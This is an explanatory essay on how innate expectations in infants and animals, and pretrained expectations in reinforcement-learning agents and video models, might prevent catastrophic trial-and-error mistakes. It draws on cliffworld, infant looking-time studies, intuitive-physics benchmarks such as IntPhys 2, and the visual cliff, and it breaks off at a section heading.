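# Innate and pretrained expectations as protection against catastrophic trial and error

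## Why trial and error can be catastrophic, and what prior knowledge changes

In trial-and-error learning, a learner acts and then becomes more or less likely to act that way again, depending on whether the result was good or bad. Human infants and other animals learn a great deal this way, and so do many artificial intelligence systems. But some mistakes permanently disable the learner, or kill it before it can learn from them.

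Psychologists, biologists and computer scientists have therefore asked what a learner knows before it acts. An infant's prior knowledge may include innate expectations about objects, places and people. A machine's often comes from pretraining, in which engineers train a network on a large body of text, video or recorded behaviour before giving it a new task. How well such expectations prevent a learner's worst mistakes is mostly an empirical question, and the answer may differ between infants and machines.

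### Learning by reward

Reinforcement learning (RL) is the branch of machine learning that formalizes trial and error. An agent, which may be a robot or a program in a simulated world, takes an action in some state, receives a reward (a number, possibly negative), and moves to a new state. It chooses actions according to its policy, written π(a|s), which gives the probability of taking action a in state s. Training changes the policy to increase the agent's expected total reward.

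*An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (Jensen, 2023) uses a small example called cliffworld. The agent starts in one corner of a grid, and the goal lies along the same side, with a cliff in between. The agent gains 50 points for reaching the goal, loses 100 for walking off the cliff, and loses 1 for every other step, which discourages extra steps. The best route runs right along the cliff edge.

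At first the agent does not know where the cliff is, so it has to explore by taking actions with uncertain outcomes and learning from them. A common method is to choose the action that currently looks best, except for a small probability ε of choosing at random. If ε is 0.1 and the agent has four possible moves, it has a 2.5% chance of randomly stepping off the cliff at each step along the edge. Over ten such steps, the chance of a fall is 22%, even if the agent has already worked out the best route. In Jensen's simulations, squares beside the cliff get low values under a random policy even when they are close to the goal, because an agent moving at random often falls from them.

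The agent in cliffworld learns about the cliff by falling off it. This works only because the fall ends the episode (one run through the task) and the agent starts a new one back in its corner, keeping what it learned. A catastrophic error is a mistake the learner cannot undo or survive, so it can learn nothing afterwards. By that definition, the fall in cliffworld brings a large penalty but is not catastrophic.

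Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, point out that RL theory mostly assumes ergodic environments, in which some policy leads from any state to any other. An agent in such an environment faces no real danger, because it can always get back to where it was. Real environments, however, contain traps. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes an odd consequence: once an agent is in a trap, all its actions are equally bad and therefore all count as optimal. Cohen and colleagues prove that, under fairly general assumptions, an agent that explores enough to guarantee eventual optimality ends up destroyed or incapacitated.

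### What a one per cent risk does

A simple calculation shows how quickly small risks add up. Suppose that every step carries a 1% risk of irrecoverable failure. The chance of surviving n steps at a per-step risk p is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

With p = 0.01, the agent's chance of surviving 100 steps is about 37%, and its chance of surviving 300 is about 5%. Learning improves these odds only if it lowers p before the catastrophe happens. If the agent could halve its per-step risk every ten steps, starting from 1%, its chance of surviving indefinitely would be about 82%.

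That improvement is hard to get from experience when the only sign of a danger is the fatal event itself, because a surviving agent has seen only uneventful steps. It would need about 300 of them to reject a 1% risk per step at the conventional 5% significance level, and an agent that ran that risk would have had only a 5% chance of surviving that long. Near misses, pain and warnings from others can provide the missing evidence, where they exist. Otherwise the risk has to be low from the start. Lowering it from 1% to 0.1% before the first step raises the chance of surviving 100 steps from 37% to 90%, even without learning.

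Engineers who want RL to work outside simulators now routinely argue for giving agents prior knowledge. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) observes that poor performance is acceptable while an agent learns, but that the agent must stay safe in every episode, including the earliest. The paper treats prior knowledge as crucial for anticipating danger without harmful trial and error.

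### What a prior is and where it comes from

A prior is what a learner expects or tends to do before it has any experience of a situation. For example, a learner may expect that a solid object will not pass through a wall, or it may tend to back away from a certain smell, which need not involve any belief about the world.

Lindström, Selbing and Olsson (2016), in *Co-Evolution of Social Learning and Evolutionary Preparedness in Dangerous Environments*, give a version simple enough to compute. Their simulated agents choose among ten options. Each option i has a learned value Qᵢ, which experience updates, and an inherited preference Pᵢ, which experience leaves alone. The probability of choosing option i is

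e^(Qᵢ + Pᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(Qⱼ + Pⱼ)

A newborn agent in this model has the same Q for every option, so with no inherited preferences it picks each one 10% of the time. If one option kills half of the agents that choose it, a newborn faces a 5% risk of death on its first step. An inherited preference of −3 against that option cuts the chance of choosing it to about 0.55%, and the risk of death to under 0.3%. If nothing else changed, the chance of surviving twenty steps would rise from 36% to about 95%. Learning can still offset the preference if the option's learned value rises 3 points above that of the others, and the agent will then choose it as often as any other.

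Priors come from evolution, from an individual's own earlier experience, from pretraining on data, and from design by engineers. *Expanded taxonomies of human memory* gives an example of an evolved prior: many animals pull a limb away from a painful stimulus from birth, because ancestors with this tendency were more likely to survive and reproduce. Individuals also acquire priors during their lives, as when a child who has burnt a hand on one stove is careful around the next. For pretraining, Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, gives the example of a network trained to tell elephants from giraffes and then used as the starting point for one that distinguishes trees or cars. Zador's example of design is the convolutional network, an image-recognition system whose wiring exploits the fact that an object's identity doesn't depend on where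 it appears in the picture.

In practice, the sources mix. Wendl and colleagues, for example, start their agents from cautious policies derived from recorded data or from simulators that people built. Knowing a prior's source is still useful because it suggests where the prior will go wrong. Evolved tendencies fit the environments where an animal's ancestors lived, while pretrained ones fit their training data.

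### Why early does not mean innate

"Innate" here means present without having been learned from experience, though the word usually implies more. *New thinking, innateness and inherited representation* distinguishes three properties that people conflate under the word (a fixed course of development, absence of learning, and genetic coding) and warns that one can't be reliably inferred from another. For example, a trait that is present without learning can still change with practice.

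The most common argument for innateness is based on early appearance. Cain's *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition* presents it as a "poverty of the stimulus" argument, in which knowledge must be innate if children show it before they could plausibly have had the experience needed to learn it. The argument depends on how much experience a child could plausibly have had by then. A four-month-old has had four months of looking at things, and learning starts before birth. *Origins of Knowledge* (Versace and Vallortigara, 2015) describes how ducklings come to prefer the calls of their own species partly through hearing calls while still in the egg. Babies of two to four months prefer consonant to dissonant sounds, but a fetus can hear, so exposure in the womb may explain the preference. An ability that appears late can also be mistaken for a learned one, since an unlearned ability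 may need months to mature.

Experiments that remove the opportunity to learn provide better evidence. Testing newborns removes most of it. Within hours of birth, human babies follow a schematic face further than a scrambled one, and newly hatched chicks that have never seen a face also prefer face-like patterns. Controlled rearing goes further, because the experimenter decides what the young animal experiences. Zador cites deer mice, whose species differ in the length and complexity of the burrows they dig. Pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. Fostering rules out learning from the biological parents' example, though not influences before birth. In *Spontaneous biases enhance generalization in the neonate brain* (2025), Wang, Vasas and colleagues exposed newborn chicks to an artificial companion of a single colour and then tested them on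 other colours. The chicks generalised in ways that did not fit an unbiased learner.

Nobody can ethically raise a human baby like this, so much of the evidence comes from chicks. Chicks are precocial, meaning they walk and feed themselves soon after hatching, so researchers can test them before they have learned much. Humans are altricial, meaning they are helpless at first and depend on care. *Core knowledge as a neuro-ethologist views it* (2024) argues that proper comparisons between precocial and altricial species can reveal innate priors. Such comparisons show that a vertebrate brain can have a given expectation innately. We still have to infer that the human brain has it too, and the inference is stronger where newborn babies behave like the chicks. Medicine occasionally provides a more direct test. Versace and Vallortigara mention children who gained sight between the ages of 8 and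 16 after early blindness and were susceptible to two classic visual illusions as soon as they could see.

### Why evolution might supply the knowledge

There is also reason to expect innate knowledge even without evidence from infants. In Cain's summary, which draws on the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, learning takes time and can be very dangerous when it concerns survival. Innate knowledge of a feature of the world is plausible where that feature has stayed constant throughout a species' history and knowing about it is vital.

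Zador illustrates the disadvantage of slow learning with two competing species. One performs at 98% of its adult level from birth, while the other starts at 50% and needs a month of learning to catch up. If both reach the same adult level, the first outcompetes the second because more of its young survive that month and its generations are shorter. The second can win if learning leads to a higher adult level, as it may when the environment changes within a lifetime. An animal might inherit a tendency to look for trees, for example, but it has to learn where the local fruit grows.

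*Learning Not to Learn* (Lange and Sprekeler, 2020) works out where the boundary lies in a minimal case. An agent has T turns and two levers. One lever always gives a reward of zero. The other has an unknown average reward, drawn afresh for each lifetime from a bell curve centred on −1, and individual rewards scatter around that average. The best plan is to try the uncertain lever n times and then settle on whichever lever looks better, so the problem is to choose n. Each trial loses 1 on average, and the agent can benefit from what it learns only in the remaining T − n turns.

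The best n is zero in two situations. In one, lifetimes differ so little that the uncertain lever is almost never worth choosing. In the other, the uncertain lever may well be better, but its payments are so noisy that the agent would die before it could benefit from finding out. Longer lifetimes shrink the range of conditions in which not learning is best. Lange and Sprekeler trained neural networks over many such lifetimes and found the same split between learning and not learning. Networks trained in the conditions where not learning is best stuck to the safe lever even in tests where the other one was better.

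None of the levers in that model is deadly, so it covers slow learning but not danger. In simulations by Lindström and colleagues, up to seven of ten options were deadly, and inherited preferences could mutate and spread through a population of 100 agents over 50,000 time steps. Populations with inherited preferences had a much lower death rate than those without, but they generally collected less reward because their members stuck to a few options and missed better ones. A fatal choice removed an agent before it could update its values, so agents that learned only from their own experience had to inherit any negative value for a deadly option. Inherited preferences contributed little when the deadly options changed over time.

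The results of models like these follow from their assumptions, but there is some evidence from living animals. The University of Missouri–St. Louis (UMSL, 2014) reports an experiment in which Aimee Dunlap and David Stephens controlled how reliably odour or colour signalled a consequence for populations of fruit flies. The populations evolved to learn better about odour than colour, or the reverse, as the researchers' model predicted. The flies inherited a readiness to learn one thing rather than another, which is a weaker kind of prior than a ready-made fear.

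None of this shows that human infants have any particular piece of innate knowledge, and some facts about humans are evidence against it. Cain reviews two of them as objections to the view that the mind is a collection of evolved special-purpose modules. First, people live everywhere from the tropics to the Arctic, relying on local knowledge that no common ancestor could have passed on in the genes. Second, human childhood is unusually long, and a common explanation is that this frees children to learn while others meet their needs. A baby whom adults carry, feed and watch makes few life-or-death choices alone, so selection for innate knowledge may have been weaker in babies than in chicks. The evolutionary argument is best treated as a testable hypothesis. If it is right, innate knowledge should concentrate on old, stable and deadly features of the world, and should be missing for recent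 dangers such as electric sockets.

### Where infants and RL agents part ways

Zador's account partly supports the idea that pretraining does for a machine what evolution did for the infant. He compares evolution to an outer loop of optimisation that runs over generations and individual learning to an inner loop within each life, and training an artificial network has to do what both loops do.

But evolution, the outer loop, passes on very little information. The human genome holds at most about one gigabyte. Listing every connection in a brain of 10¹¹ neurons, each with a thousand or more connections, would take around 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, which by Zador's estimate exceeds the genome's capacity by about six orders of magnitude. Genes can therefore specify only rules for wiring a brain. A pretrained network usually passes on all or a large share of its connection strengths, including far more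 detail than a genome could hold. Zador suspects that the genome's limited capacity is an advantage, because it favours general rules over particulars.

Evolution and pretraining also select for different things. Natural selection works through survival and reproduction, so it removes tendencies that get an animal killed. A model pretrained on text or video is corrected for predicting badly, and that objective does not by itself give a deadly mistake more weight than a harmless one.

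The agent in cliffworld starts again after each fall, and even Wendl and colleagues, who study safety, reset their agent to a new starting state for every episode. In this respect, an RL agent in training is less like an individual animal than like a lineage, which can lose many members to the same cliff and still become better adapted. An infant that dies in a fall cannot try again. An agent might fall ten times in training with pretraining and a thousand times without it, but if the falls were real, the first would kill it in either case.

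## Expectations about objects in infants and in pretrained models

An infant who already expects unsupported things to fall has less to learn by falling. Babies can't say what they expect, and in their first months they can't reach for things or crawl, so most of what psychologists know about infants' physical expectations comes from timing how long they look.

### How the looking-time test works

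Psychologists study infants' expectations with the violation-of-expectation test. The experimenter usually starts by repeating an event until the infant gets used to it and looks away sooner (habituation). The infant then watches two new outcomes that are as similar as possible, except that one appears to break a physical rule, using a trapdoor or some other trick. An observer who can't see the outcomes times how long the infant looks at each. If infants as a group look reliably longer at the impossible outcome, the experimenter concludes that they expected the possible one.

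Quanta Magazine (2025) describes a version of the experiment with a glass of water on a desk. The experimenter hides the glass behind a wooden board and then moves the board towards it. If the board keeps moving as though the glass were not there, many six-month-olds show surprise. By the age of one, almost all children partly understand that hidden objects still exist.

Much of this work concerns continuity (an object keeps existing while out of sight and moves along an unbroken path), solidity (two objects can't occupy the same place) and support (an object with nothing under it falls). Infants expect continuity and solidity early. Garrido's *Learning to understand intuitive physics from natural videos* puts object permanence, the part of continuity about hidden objects, at three months. For solidity, Elizabeth Spelke and colleagues reported in 1992 that four-month-olds looked longer when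 a ball seemed to have passed through a barrier, as did infants of two and a half months in one version of the experiment.

Infants' expectations about support develop in stages. *Expectancy violations promote learning in young children* (Stahl and Feigenson, 2017) summarizes evidence that infants look longer at objects that hover than at objects resting on a surface. But in experiments by the psychologist Renée Baillargeon, three-month-olds expected a box to stay up if it touched a platform at all, even on the side. At about five months, they expected it to stay up only if it sat on top. At about six and a half months, they also took account of how much of the box rested on the platform. Before that, they apparently saw nothing wrong with a box hanging mostly over the edge. The last stage probably matters most for safety, because real falls often start from something that is partly supported.

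All these ages are the youngest at which some particular display has worked, and another display can shift them by months.

### Core knowledge or very fast learning

In *Précis of What Babies Know*, Spelke (2024) attributes these early expectations to core knowledge, which consists of at least six inherited systems for places, objects, agents, social beings, number and geometry. On her account, the systems work automatically and unconsciously from birth. She places them between perception and belief because they operate like vision but concern things that nobody can see directly, such as the solidity of an untouched object. Other animals share them, which suggests that they evolved long ago. *What Babies Know* (Spelke, 2022) contrasts them with general learning by association, which can pick up any regularity but needs a lot of data, whereas infants learn quickly and flexibly from much less.

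The object system has odd limits, and these are part of the argument for it. Philip Kellman and Spelke showed four-month-olds a rod whose middle was hidden behind a block. If the visible ends moved together, the babies perceived a single connected rod. If the rod was stationary, they later looked equally at a whole rod and at two short pieces, as if they had formed no view about what was behind the block. Fei Xu and Susan Carey showed ten-month-olds a toy duck and a child's shoe that came out in turn from opposite sides of one screen. The babies showed no surprise when the screen was removed to reveal only one object, although they had noticed that the duck and the shoe were different. Infants seem to track objects mostly by where they are and how they move, and much less by what they look like. One might expect a general-purpose learner to have discovered by ten months that objects don't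 change from one kind into another.

Tomer Ullman and Joshua Tenenbaum have suggested that such a system in infants may work like the physics engine in a video game, which takes the positions and motions of objects and computes where they will be a moment later. Spelke guesses that newborns might come to have it through spontaneous activity before birth that simulates solid objects moving and colliding. In fetal mice, spontaneous activity in the eye resembles the flow of images that the animal will later see as it walks.

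The rival account is that babies learn these regularities very fast. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) equates 868 hours of video with about three months of a child's waking experience, so a three-month-old has already had a lot of data to learn from. The paper also distinguishes innate learning machinery, such as the brain's wiring and what it tries to predict, from innate content, such as the concept of an object. A baby could inherit only the machinery and then learn about solidity by watching.

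Controlled rearing of newly hatched chicks can help decide between these accounts. Cinzia Chiandetti and Giorgio Vallortigara (2011) reared each chick alone with a small object, and the chick became attached to it as if to a mother. The chicks learned to follow the object when it disappeared behind a screen. They then faced two screens, only one of which was tall, wide or slanted enough to conceal the object, and they went to that one. Chicks that had never been able to touch the object did just as well.

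Justin Wood and colleagues (2024) tried to teach chicks that objects do not move continuously by raising some of them in a virtual world where objects teleported whenever they were out of view. After seeing thousands of these events and no normal ones, the chicks still searched as though objects persisted and moved continuously. Chicks raised in a world where no object ever hid another did the same. Fast learning seems unlikely to produce an expectation that survives this much contrary evidence.

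The case that chicks innately expect continuity is strong. Newborns provide some evidence for the same expectation in humans, since they perceive a partly hidden rod as a whole if it moves in rapid jumps. Spelke takes the need for jumps as a sign that the superior colliculus, an evolutionarily old structure beneath the cortex, is responsible for this perception. These findings have little bearing on expectations about physical support, which infants master gradually, in a way that looks more like learning.

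### What longer looking means

Some psychologists doubt that infants look longer because something impossible has happened. The possible and impossible outcomes have to look different, and infants reliably look longer at scenes that are visually new. *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* reports that developmental psychologists still disagree about whether visual features alone could explain the result for any given pair of events. In a famous 1985 experiment by Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman, five-month-olds looked longer at a screen that swung backwards through the space a hidden box should have filled than at a screen that stopped at the box. Susan Rivera and colleagues argued in 1999 that infants may prefer the longer swing because it contains more motion.

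Total looking time is also a crude measure. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (Xu and Cai, 2026) cites experiments in which gaze at particular regions, or moment-to-moment changes in pupil size, revealed reactions that total looking time did not.

Defenders of the method reply that habituation makes most of the scene familiar, and *Exploring individual differences in infants' looking preferences for impossible events* describes continuity and solidity tasks as having strong construct validity, meaning they measure what they are supposed to measure. Researchers have also recorded changes in infants' facial expressions, pupils and brain activity after impossible events. These changes make the reaction hard to dismiss, but visual novelty could in principle cause them too, so they do not show why infants react. Infants' actions after the event are better evidence of the cause.

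### How infants test an object that breaks the rules

Stahl and Feigenson (2015), in *Observing the unexpected enhances infants' learning and exploration*, tested 110 infants aged 11 months in four experiments. In the first, 20 infants watched a toy car or ball roll down a ramp and behind a screen, where a solid wall blocked its path. The top of the wall showed above the screen. When the experimenter removed the screen, ten infants saw the toy resting against the wall and ten saw it on the far side. Another 20 infants saw an experimenter hide a ball or block behind the left-hand of two screens. When the screens came up, ten infants saw the toy where it had been hidden and ten saw it behind the right-hand screen. Each infant had only ten seconds to look at the outcome. Looking times were about the same for possible and impossible outcomes, so any later difference in learning could not be due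 to longer looking.

The experimenter then taught the infants that the toy made a certain sound, such as a squeak, which they could not have known beforehand. In the test, the toy and a new object moved up and down together while the sound played. Each infant's learning score was the increase in the share of looking that went to the original toy, compared with a silent baseline. Infants who had seen a possible outcome showed no sign of learning the sound. Those who had seen an impossible outcome did learn it, both for solidity (p = 0.01) and for continuity (p = 0.005), and learning differed significantly between possible and impossible outcomes (p = 0.002).

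Stahl and Feigenson showed 20 more infants an impossible event and taught them the sound, but played a different one in the test. These infants did not turn to the toy, which suggests that the earlier infants were not just fascinated by it and would not have looked at it whatever they heard. Another ten infants saw an impossible event and were then taught about an unrelated toy. They showed no learning either, which suggests that surprise does not simply make infants more alert to everything.

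The fourth experiment measured exploration in 40 infants. Half saw the solidity event again. The other half saw an experimenter push a toy along a surface. The toy either stayed fully supported or went over the edge and hung in the air. As before, ten infants saw each outcome. Each infant then had 60 seconds to play with the toy from the event and a new one. Infants who had seen a possible event showed no preference, while those who had seen an impossible one explored the toy from the event more (p = 0.027).

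Infants explored a toy differently depending on which rule it had broken. Infants who had seen a toy pass through a wall tended to bang it rather than drop it, compared with infants who had seen the wall stop it (p = 0.029). Infants who had seen a toy float tended to drop it rather than bang it (p = 0.056, just short of the usual significance threshold). Infants showed no such pattern with a new toy. Stahl and Feigenson interpret this as a simple form of hypothesis testing, since banging an object tests whether it is solid and dropping it tests whether it falls.

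The groups were small and several results are close to the 5% significance threshold, so the details are somewhat tentative. Perez and Feigenson (2022) describe a related experiment by Sim and Xu that supports the same conclusion. Thirteen-month-olds watched someone draw balls from two boxes that each held balls of many colours. One draw produced balls of a single colour, which is very unlikely by chance, and the infants later spent more time reaching into that box.

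Surprise drew the infants towards the object that had behaved unexpectedly, which is a problem for a learner in danger. Banging a toy car on a tray is a safe and sensible way to learn about it, but the same response to a live wire would bring the child closer to harm. Surprise isn't always a good guide to learning either. *Individual Differences in Infants' Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity* points out that children who attended only to the most surprising events could get stuck on random, unlearnable things, such as the pattern of raindrops.

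Also, a violation of expectation comes after the event, whereas avoiding harm requires predicting the result of an action before taking it, and holding back if the result is bad. An infant might be quite sure that a toy will fall off the edge of a table without expecting that they would fall too. Only experiments with real drop-offs can show whether infants expect this.

### When a good expectation gives the wrong answer

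Some expectations are right so often that children keep using them even where they fail. Bruce Hood (1995) built a frame with openings at the top and boxes at the bottom, joined by opaque tubes that crossed over one another. When a ball went into an opening, two-year-olds tended to search in the box directly below it, although they could see the tube leading elsewhere. They expected the ball to fall straight down, as things do nearly everywhere, and many repeated the mistake trial after trial. Psychologists call this the gravity error.

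Joh, Jaswal and Keen (2011) found that three-year-olds made fewer gravity errors when an adult told them to imagine the ball rolling through the tube. These children already had the knowledge they needed but weren't using it.

Older children can also fail to act on expectations that infants appear to have. Hood, Carey and Prasada (2000) dropped a ball behind a screen that concealed a solid shelf. Two-year-olds who knew about the shelf often searched underneath it, as if the ball had gone through. Yet much younger infants look longer when a ball appears to pass through a solid shelf. It may be easier to react to a finished event than to predict one and search accordingly. Long looking at four months does not guarantee that a child can use the same expectation to choose an action, even at two years.

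### The same test for pretrained models

Computer scientists now give the violation-of-expectation test to pretrained models. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, tested V-JEPA, a network from Meta that learns by filling in missing parts of videos. V-JEPA has an encoder, which turns frames into lists of numbers that summarise their content, and a predictor, which uses the visible part of a video to predict the numbers for the missing part. To measure "surprise", the researchers give the model the start of a video and have it predict the summary of the next frames. The prediction error E is the distance between this prediction and the encoder's summary of the frames that actually follow. For a matched pair of videos, the score is

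S = E(impossible) − E(possible)

and the model passes if S is positive. Guessing would give 50%.

V-JEPA passed 98% of pairs on IntPhys, a benchmark of simple animated scenes, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. A model that predicts raw pixels did little better than an untrained network, as did two multimodal language models of the time, which answered in words.

The results also varied by property. On GRASP, a smaller version of V-JEPA got 98% on support, compared with 58% for untrained networks. But on solidity, it did not do significantly better than untrained networks on either GRASP or InfLevel. Infants seem to develop in roughly the opposite order, understanding solidity first and support fully only later.

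Garrido and colleagues argue that their findings challenge the idea that core knowledge has to be built in, since even a model trained on 128 hours of video scored above chance. The experiment shows that a general learner can extract some of this knowledge from video, but not that babies learn it that way, and chicks apparently don't.

The scores also reflect favourable settings, because the researchers chose the length of past video that gave the best result for each model and property. *Time-JEPA* (2026) instead applied one fixed setting to all 2,048 pairs in the relevant part of GRASP. V-JEPA scored 50.7%, about chance, and the paper's new model scored 57.8%.

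### IntPhys 2 and what the models missed

V-JEPA had scored close to the maximum on IntPhys, so Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) built a harder benchmark, *IntPhys 2*, from 1,416 realistic computer-generated videos. It covers permanence, immutability (objects keep their shape), continuity and solidity. In every scene, something goes out of view for a while, often because the camera moves.

The videos come in sets of four. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path that either is clear or has a brick obstacle on it. The ball should roll straight on if the path is clear and change course if it hits the obstacle. Each movement is therefore possible in one setting and impossible in the other, so a model can't succeed just by treating one kind of movement as less likely. This design partly addresses the old complaint about visual differences in infant experiments.

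| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | – | 96.4% | 92.4% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| Cosmos-4B | 85.4% | 49.4% | 48.8% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The main-set figures for models are each model's best result over multiple runs. V-JEPA's performance fell from near-perfect to near chance when the scenes became more complicated and required longer memory of objects. People had little trouble with the same videos.

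Researchers have since looked for physical knowledge inside the models by training a small classifier, called a probe, on a model's internal numbers. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports probe accuracies of roughly 55% to 68% on IntPhys 2 for both video generators and encoders. Results depend heavily on the probe. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026), accuracy for V-JEPA 2 was 41% with a linear probe and 78% with one that could combine information across time. The models evidently contain some information about physics, but a probe's success doesn't mean that a model uses this information in its own predictions.

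### Learning physics from a child's point of view

If babies learn physics by watching, a model trained on what they see might learn it too. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) trained V-JEPA on 472 hours of video from three young children's head-mounted cameras. It scored 50% on IntPhys 2. Three comparison models, one trained on over a million hours of video, scored between 52% and 54%. Su and colleagues suggest that children may learn physics partly by connecting what they see with how they move, which a camera does not record. Xu and Cai trained a similar model on a larger collection of children's recordings, and it also scored about 50% on simpler animations.

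Aw and colleagues had much better results with a different design. Their model is given one video frame and a small part of the next, and predicts the rest. After training on 868 hours of children's video, it scored close to 100% in most categories of a new test in which a hand moves one or two objects. The test covers support, pushing and whether objects hold together. A version trained on 132 hours of video from a single child did about as well on most tasks. This is fairly good evidence that a suitably designed model can learn some physics from ordinary experience without innate content.

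The test was easy, however. The model received the hand's final position, and a prediction counted as correct if it was closer to the true outcome than the starting frame was. The test did not cover object permanence. The recordings also came from a single child aged 9 to 30 months, well past the age at which infants first react to impossible events, so they include scenes that a three-month-old has never had the chance to see.

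### Prediction error as an alarm

A model's prediction error may be an unreliable warning that something is physically wrong. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) tested V-JEPA 2 on animations in which a ball drops towards either a solid platform or an opening, and then either stops at platform height or keeps falling. Falling through the platform and stopping over the opening are physically impossible. The model's average error was higher when the ball stopped, whatever was beneath it, so a ball falling through the solid platform produced less error on average than a ball landing on it.

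They then set an alarm threshold using separate clips. The alarm went off for about 69% of normal clips, including every one in which a ball came to rest on a solid platform. It also missed nearly half of the balls that passed through the platform. Overall accuracy was 53.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. A robot that stopped at every such alarm would often stop during normal events and still miss many real violations.

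A model can also pass for the wrong reason. Xu and Cai marked where and when each violation became visible and compared the error there with the average error over the whole scene. For one model, the two measures disagreed on 43 of 150 pairs (28.7%). In 19 of these, the overall score was right only because of errors elsewhere in the scene.

World models that predict the results of an agent's own actions are more directly relevant to RL, and they have similar problems. *LeWorldModel* (2026) reports that such a model's error rises when an object teleports. Hristov and colleagues tested this model and two others, and found that mismatched actions raised the error, but so did changes of colour.

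### Predicting what happens at the edge

Most of these tests measure a reaction to an event that has already happened. *The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead measures prediction in cases where a tiny difference decides the outcome. In a typical pair of images, one shows a box a few millimetres before the point at which it will tip off a table, and the other shows it just past that point. The model has to predict the outcome from each still image and passes only if it gets both right, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

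Luo and colleagues tested 11 models that generate video from a starting image, and the best had an average score of 18.3%. The models did worse than guessing because they usually generated the same outcome for both images in a pair, in 72% of real-world pairs and 89% of simulated ones. When the researchers told the best model what should happen, its score rose to 73.7%, so it could usually generate the correct outcome but usually failed to predict it without being told.

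Gemini 4 Argon, a vision-language model that answers in words, got 87.3% of the real-world pairs right, compared with 31.3% for the best video model. Most of these "real-world" images were edited photographs or staged synthetic stills. When Gemini could write code to measure the image, it got 93.3% right. Another test moved objects gradually across the tipping point. Without measuring, Gemini was right 74.2% of the time overall but only 38% of the time just beside the tipping point. With measurement, it was right more than 99% of the time. When it erred without measuring, it tended to predict the event too early. For a box near an edge, this means expecting a fall that doesn't happen, which is the safer mistake.

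Vision-language models have a weakness that resembles the gravity error. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PhysMRV*, observe that almost all training video shows normal physics, so these models tend to describe physically reasonable events even when the video shows something else. Their method retrieves similar cases and the relevant physical rules from a store built from 3,482 training videos, and has the model check the video against them. This improved scores on IntPhys 2 and two other benchmarks without further training. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, instead provide 1.5 million examples for training video generators on permanence and solidity.

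### Whether passing the test makes a learner safer

None of these experiments measured accidents. The infants in Stahl and Feigenson's study handled harmless toys. *Exploring individual differences in infants' looking preferences for impossible events* compares infants' looking with their everyday curiosity, but comparing it with their bumps and falls would better test whether expectations protect them from accidents. For the models, the direct test would be to train two agents that differ only in their physical expectations and count the irreversible errors each makes.

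The limited evidence suggests that test scores and useful action do not always match. Meta's *Introducing the V-JEPA 2 world model and new benchmarks for physical reasoning* (2025) presents V-JEPA 2 as able to plan a robot's actions with unfamiliar objects in new environments, although the model scored under 60% on IntPhys 2. The reverse occurs in the hidden-shelf task, where two-year-olds' searches do not reflect an expectation that infants show in their looking.

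Luo and colleagues suggest that better predictions could protect an agent by letting it try thousands of actions inside a world model first and carry out only those that turned out well. The video models they tested are not ready for this, because they would usually predict the same future for a box that was safely on the table and for one that was about to fall.

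## Heights, water and snakes: which dangers infants avoid without having learned to

Falls, drowning and venomous bites have long killed people, so infants may have some innate protection against them. To test this, psychologists have placed babies near real or apparent dangers and recorded what they do.

### The visual cliff

The best-known experiment of this kind uses the visual cliff, a large table with a transparent top. On the shallow side, patterned tiles lie just under the surface, so that side looks like solid floor. On the deep side, the tiles are about 1.2 metres further down. To a baby in the middle, the deep side looks like a drop, although the transparent surface would hold them.

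The psychologists Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk placed 36 crawling babies at the centre of the table while their mothers encouraged them to move. Feminist Voices' *Eleanor J Gibson* reports that 27 babies left the centre and only three of them crawled onto the deep side. Rats reared in the dark also avoided the deep side, to Gibson and Walk's surprise, and according to Nautilus, so did day-old goats and lambs, and chicks less than 24 hours old. Gibson and Walk's *The "Visual Cliff"* (1960), published in Scientific American, concluded that every species tested by then seemed to perceive and avoid a sharp drop as soon as it could move about. Many people concluded that babies are born afraid of heights.

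The evidence that avoidance is innate is good for the day-old animals but weaker for the babies, who were old enough to crawl and some of whom may have been crawling for weeks. Burnay, Anderson and colleagues (2022) point out in *Infant Drowning Prevention* that Gibson and Walk did not compare infants at different stages of learning to move.

Later experiments distinguished seeing a drop from avoiding it. In *The role of locomotion in psychological development*, Anderson, Campos and colleagues (2013) describe a study of six-month-olds who could not yet crawl. When an experimenter lowered them towards the shallow side, they stretched out their arms to meet the surface. They did not do this over the deep side, so they could evidently see that the floor was further away. Yet they showed no wariness and landed happily on their bellies.

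### Problems with the safety glass

The transparent surface protects the babies but gives them contradictory information, since they see a drop but feel a floor. Karasik, Tamis-LeMonda and Adolph note in *Decisions at the Brink* (2016) that infants quickly learn they can cross it, so researchers can use only one trial per baby.

The glass also makes infants look more careful than they are. In one well-known study, none of the 17 babies crossed an apparent drop of 30 cm while their mothers looked frightened, but 11 moved onto the glass before turning back. At a real edge, those 11 would have fallen. The glass also rules out some sensible solutions, such as backing down feet first, and testing at only one height can't show whether a baby can tell a step from a cliff.

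Anderson and colleagues reply that the glass can't explain why avoidance develops. If babies were only learning that the surface is solid, repeated testing should make them bolder, but it made them more likely to avoid the glass. Mothers report a similar change at home, where there is no glass. This is good evidence that babies become warier, but it doesn't show that the visual cliff can measure how many babies would survive a real one.

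### How moving around makes infants wary

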